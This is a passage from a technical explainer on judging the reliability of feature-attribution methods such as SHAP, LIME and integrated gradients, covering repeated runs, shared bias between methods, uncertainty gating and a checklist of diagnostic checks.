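Rerunning an explanation shows how much of it is due to chance, if only one thing changes at a time. Drawing new random samples on the same network isolates sampling noise, while retraining with new seeds shows how much equally good networks differ. Switching from SHAP to integrated gradients often changes both the quantity being estimated and the method of estimating it, so the two can disagree without either being wrong.

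Agreement is harder to interpret. If a method's scores have a constant bias and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the expected squared error of an average over $R$ runs is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{s^2}{R}$$

Suppose the correct score for a feature is 0, the bias is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.1. The average of 100 runs will be close to 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01, so repeating the runs makes the wrong score look certain.

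Different methods can share a bias too. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two digit classifiers with the same weights but different brightness scales. Black is 0 and white is 1 in the first, while black is −1 and white is 0 in the second. A change to the constant terms in the second classifier's first layer compensates exactly for this shift, so both give the same output for every digit.

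Multiplying the gradient by the input can give a pixel with a weight of 2 different scores in the two networks. In the first network, white is 1 and black is 0, so a white pixel scores 2, a black one scores 0, and the map marks the digit. In the second, white is 0 and black is −1, so white scores 0, black scores −2, and the map marks the background. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and layer-wise relevance propagation changed in the same way. SmoothGrad had the same problem when the method it averaged did. Someone who compared these methods on the second network might take their agreement on the background as confirmation.

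Because zero now means white, the scores in the second map compare the digit with a white image instead of a black one. Using a black image as the baseline for both networks made the integrated gradients identical. But Kindermans and colleagues could still make a checkerboard appear in the maps by adding a checkerboard to every image and compensating for it inside the network. Fixing the baseline in advance and reporting it would at least let readers know what each image was compared with.

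### Using the model's uncertainty

Repeated explanations are expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which ones are likely to be unreliable. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about a kind of input. They estimate it by asking several versions of a model for the probability of a class $k$ and computing the variance:

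$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(y=k \mid x)\big]$$

For a neural network, the versions come from running it 50 times, each time with a random selection of units switched off. LIME typically needs thousands of runs for a single explanation, so the estimate adds little computation by comparison.

The researchers added noise to the inputs and measured how well the ranking of the features survived, using Kendall's tau. They compared the average for all inputs with the average for the half with the lowest uncertainty:

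| Dataset | Random forest with SHAP, all | Most certain half | Neural network with LIME, all | Most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Dry beans | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rice | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The random forests' explanations were more stable when uncertainty was low. The improvement was smaller for the neural networks, and there was none on the wine dataset. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the weak wine results to noise from subjective quality ratings, so the check may be least useful where labels are unreliable.

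They also added columns of random noise to the data, retrained the models, and measured the share of the total SHAP score that went to the original columns. This share was higher for inputs with low uncertainty. But the models in that experiment were random forests and logistic regressions, not neural networks. The scores for noise columns may also have been correct, because a model could really be relying on noise for inputs where its uncertainty is high.

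A removal test gave a similar result. Deleting the highest-ranked features changed the log-odds more when uncertainty was low, and the researchers conclude that the explanations were more faithful in those cases. But confident predictions start with larger log-odds, so deleting almost any useful feature could change them more. Deleting random features from the same inputs would have shown how much of the difference came from the explanations.

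Uncertainty estimates also can't reveal a mistake that every version of the model shares. The classifier that learned to associate birds with sky would probably label a photograph of empty sky as a bird with high confidence, and its explanation would be stable and focused. The same applies when images with a watermark are consistently mislabeled.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table includes checks from earlier sections. Objective mismatch here covers shortcuts, and also explanations that the loss left unconstrained.

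| Check | Label errors | Objective mismatch | Poor approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores, followed by human review | Yes, especially isolated errors | Sometimes, by finding training examples with a shortcut | No |
| Test data in which a suspected feature no longer predicts the label | Only errors tied to that feature | Yes, for shortcuts that someone suspects | No |
| Randomisation tests | No | No | Yes, for methods that ignore what the network learned |
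| Removing features | No | No | Yes, if highlighted features have little effect |
| Keeping features and retraining the last layer | No | No | Partly, since it also tests the data |
| Planted answers | Only errors like the planted ones | Only shortcuts like the planted ones | Yes, in the planted case |
| New samples on the same network | No | No | Sampling noise only |
| New training seeds | No | Yes, where equally good networks differ | No |
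| Model uncertainty | No | No | A warning of instability |
| Fit of a surrogate ($R^2$) | No | No | Yes, on the inputs sampled |
| Same scores computed for a random transformer | No | No | Yes, if a random network scores as well |
| Hint test for written reasoning | No | Yes, if the hint changed the answer | No |

Most of these checks don't detect suppressor variables. Finding them requires examining how each feature relates to the label in the data, and often requires some causal knowledge.

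For someone with a trained image or tabular network and limited time, a reasonable order is:

1. Write down the question, including whether it concerns the network or the world, and choose the output and baseline to match. For a classifier, a difference between two logits is usually safer than a single logit.
2. Review the training examples that influence scores rank as most suspicious. If many labels are wrong, correct them and retrain before explaining anything.
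3. Test the network on examples that break any shortcut you can think of.
4. Run the weight randomisation test with more than one similarity measure, and drop any method whose maps barely change.
5. Increase the number of samples until the top features stop changing. For a surrogate, check $R^2$ too.
6. Change the highlighted features in realistic ways and record the output, then do the same with a few features that the explanation ignores.
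7. If the conclusion is about the world, retrain with several seeds and keep only the findings that recur, then check those against the data or in an experiment.
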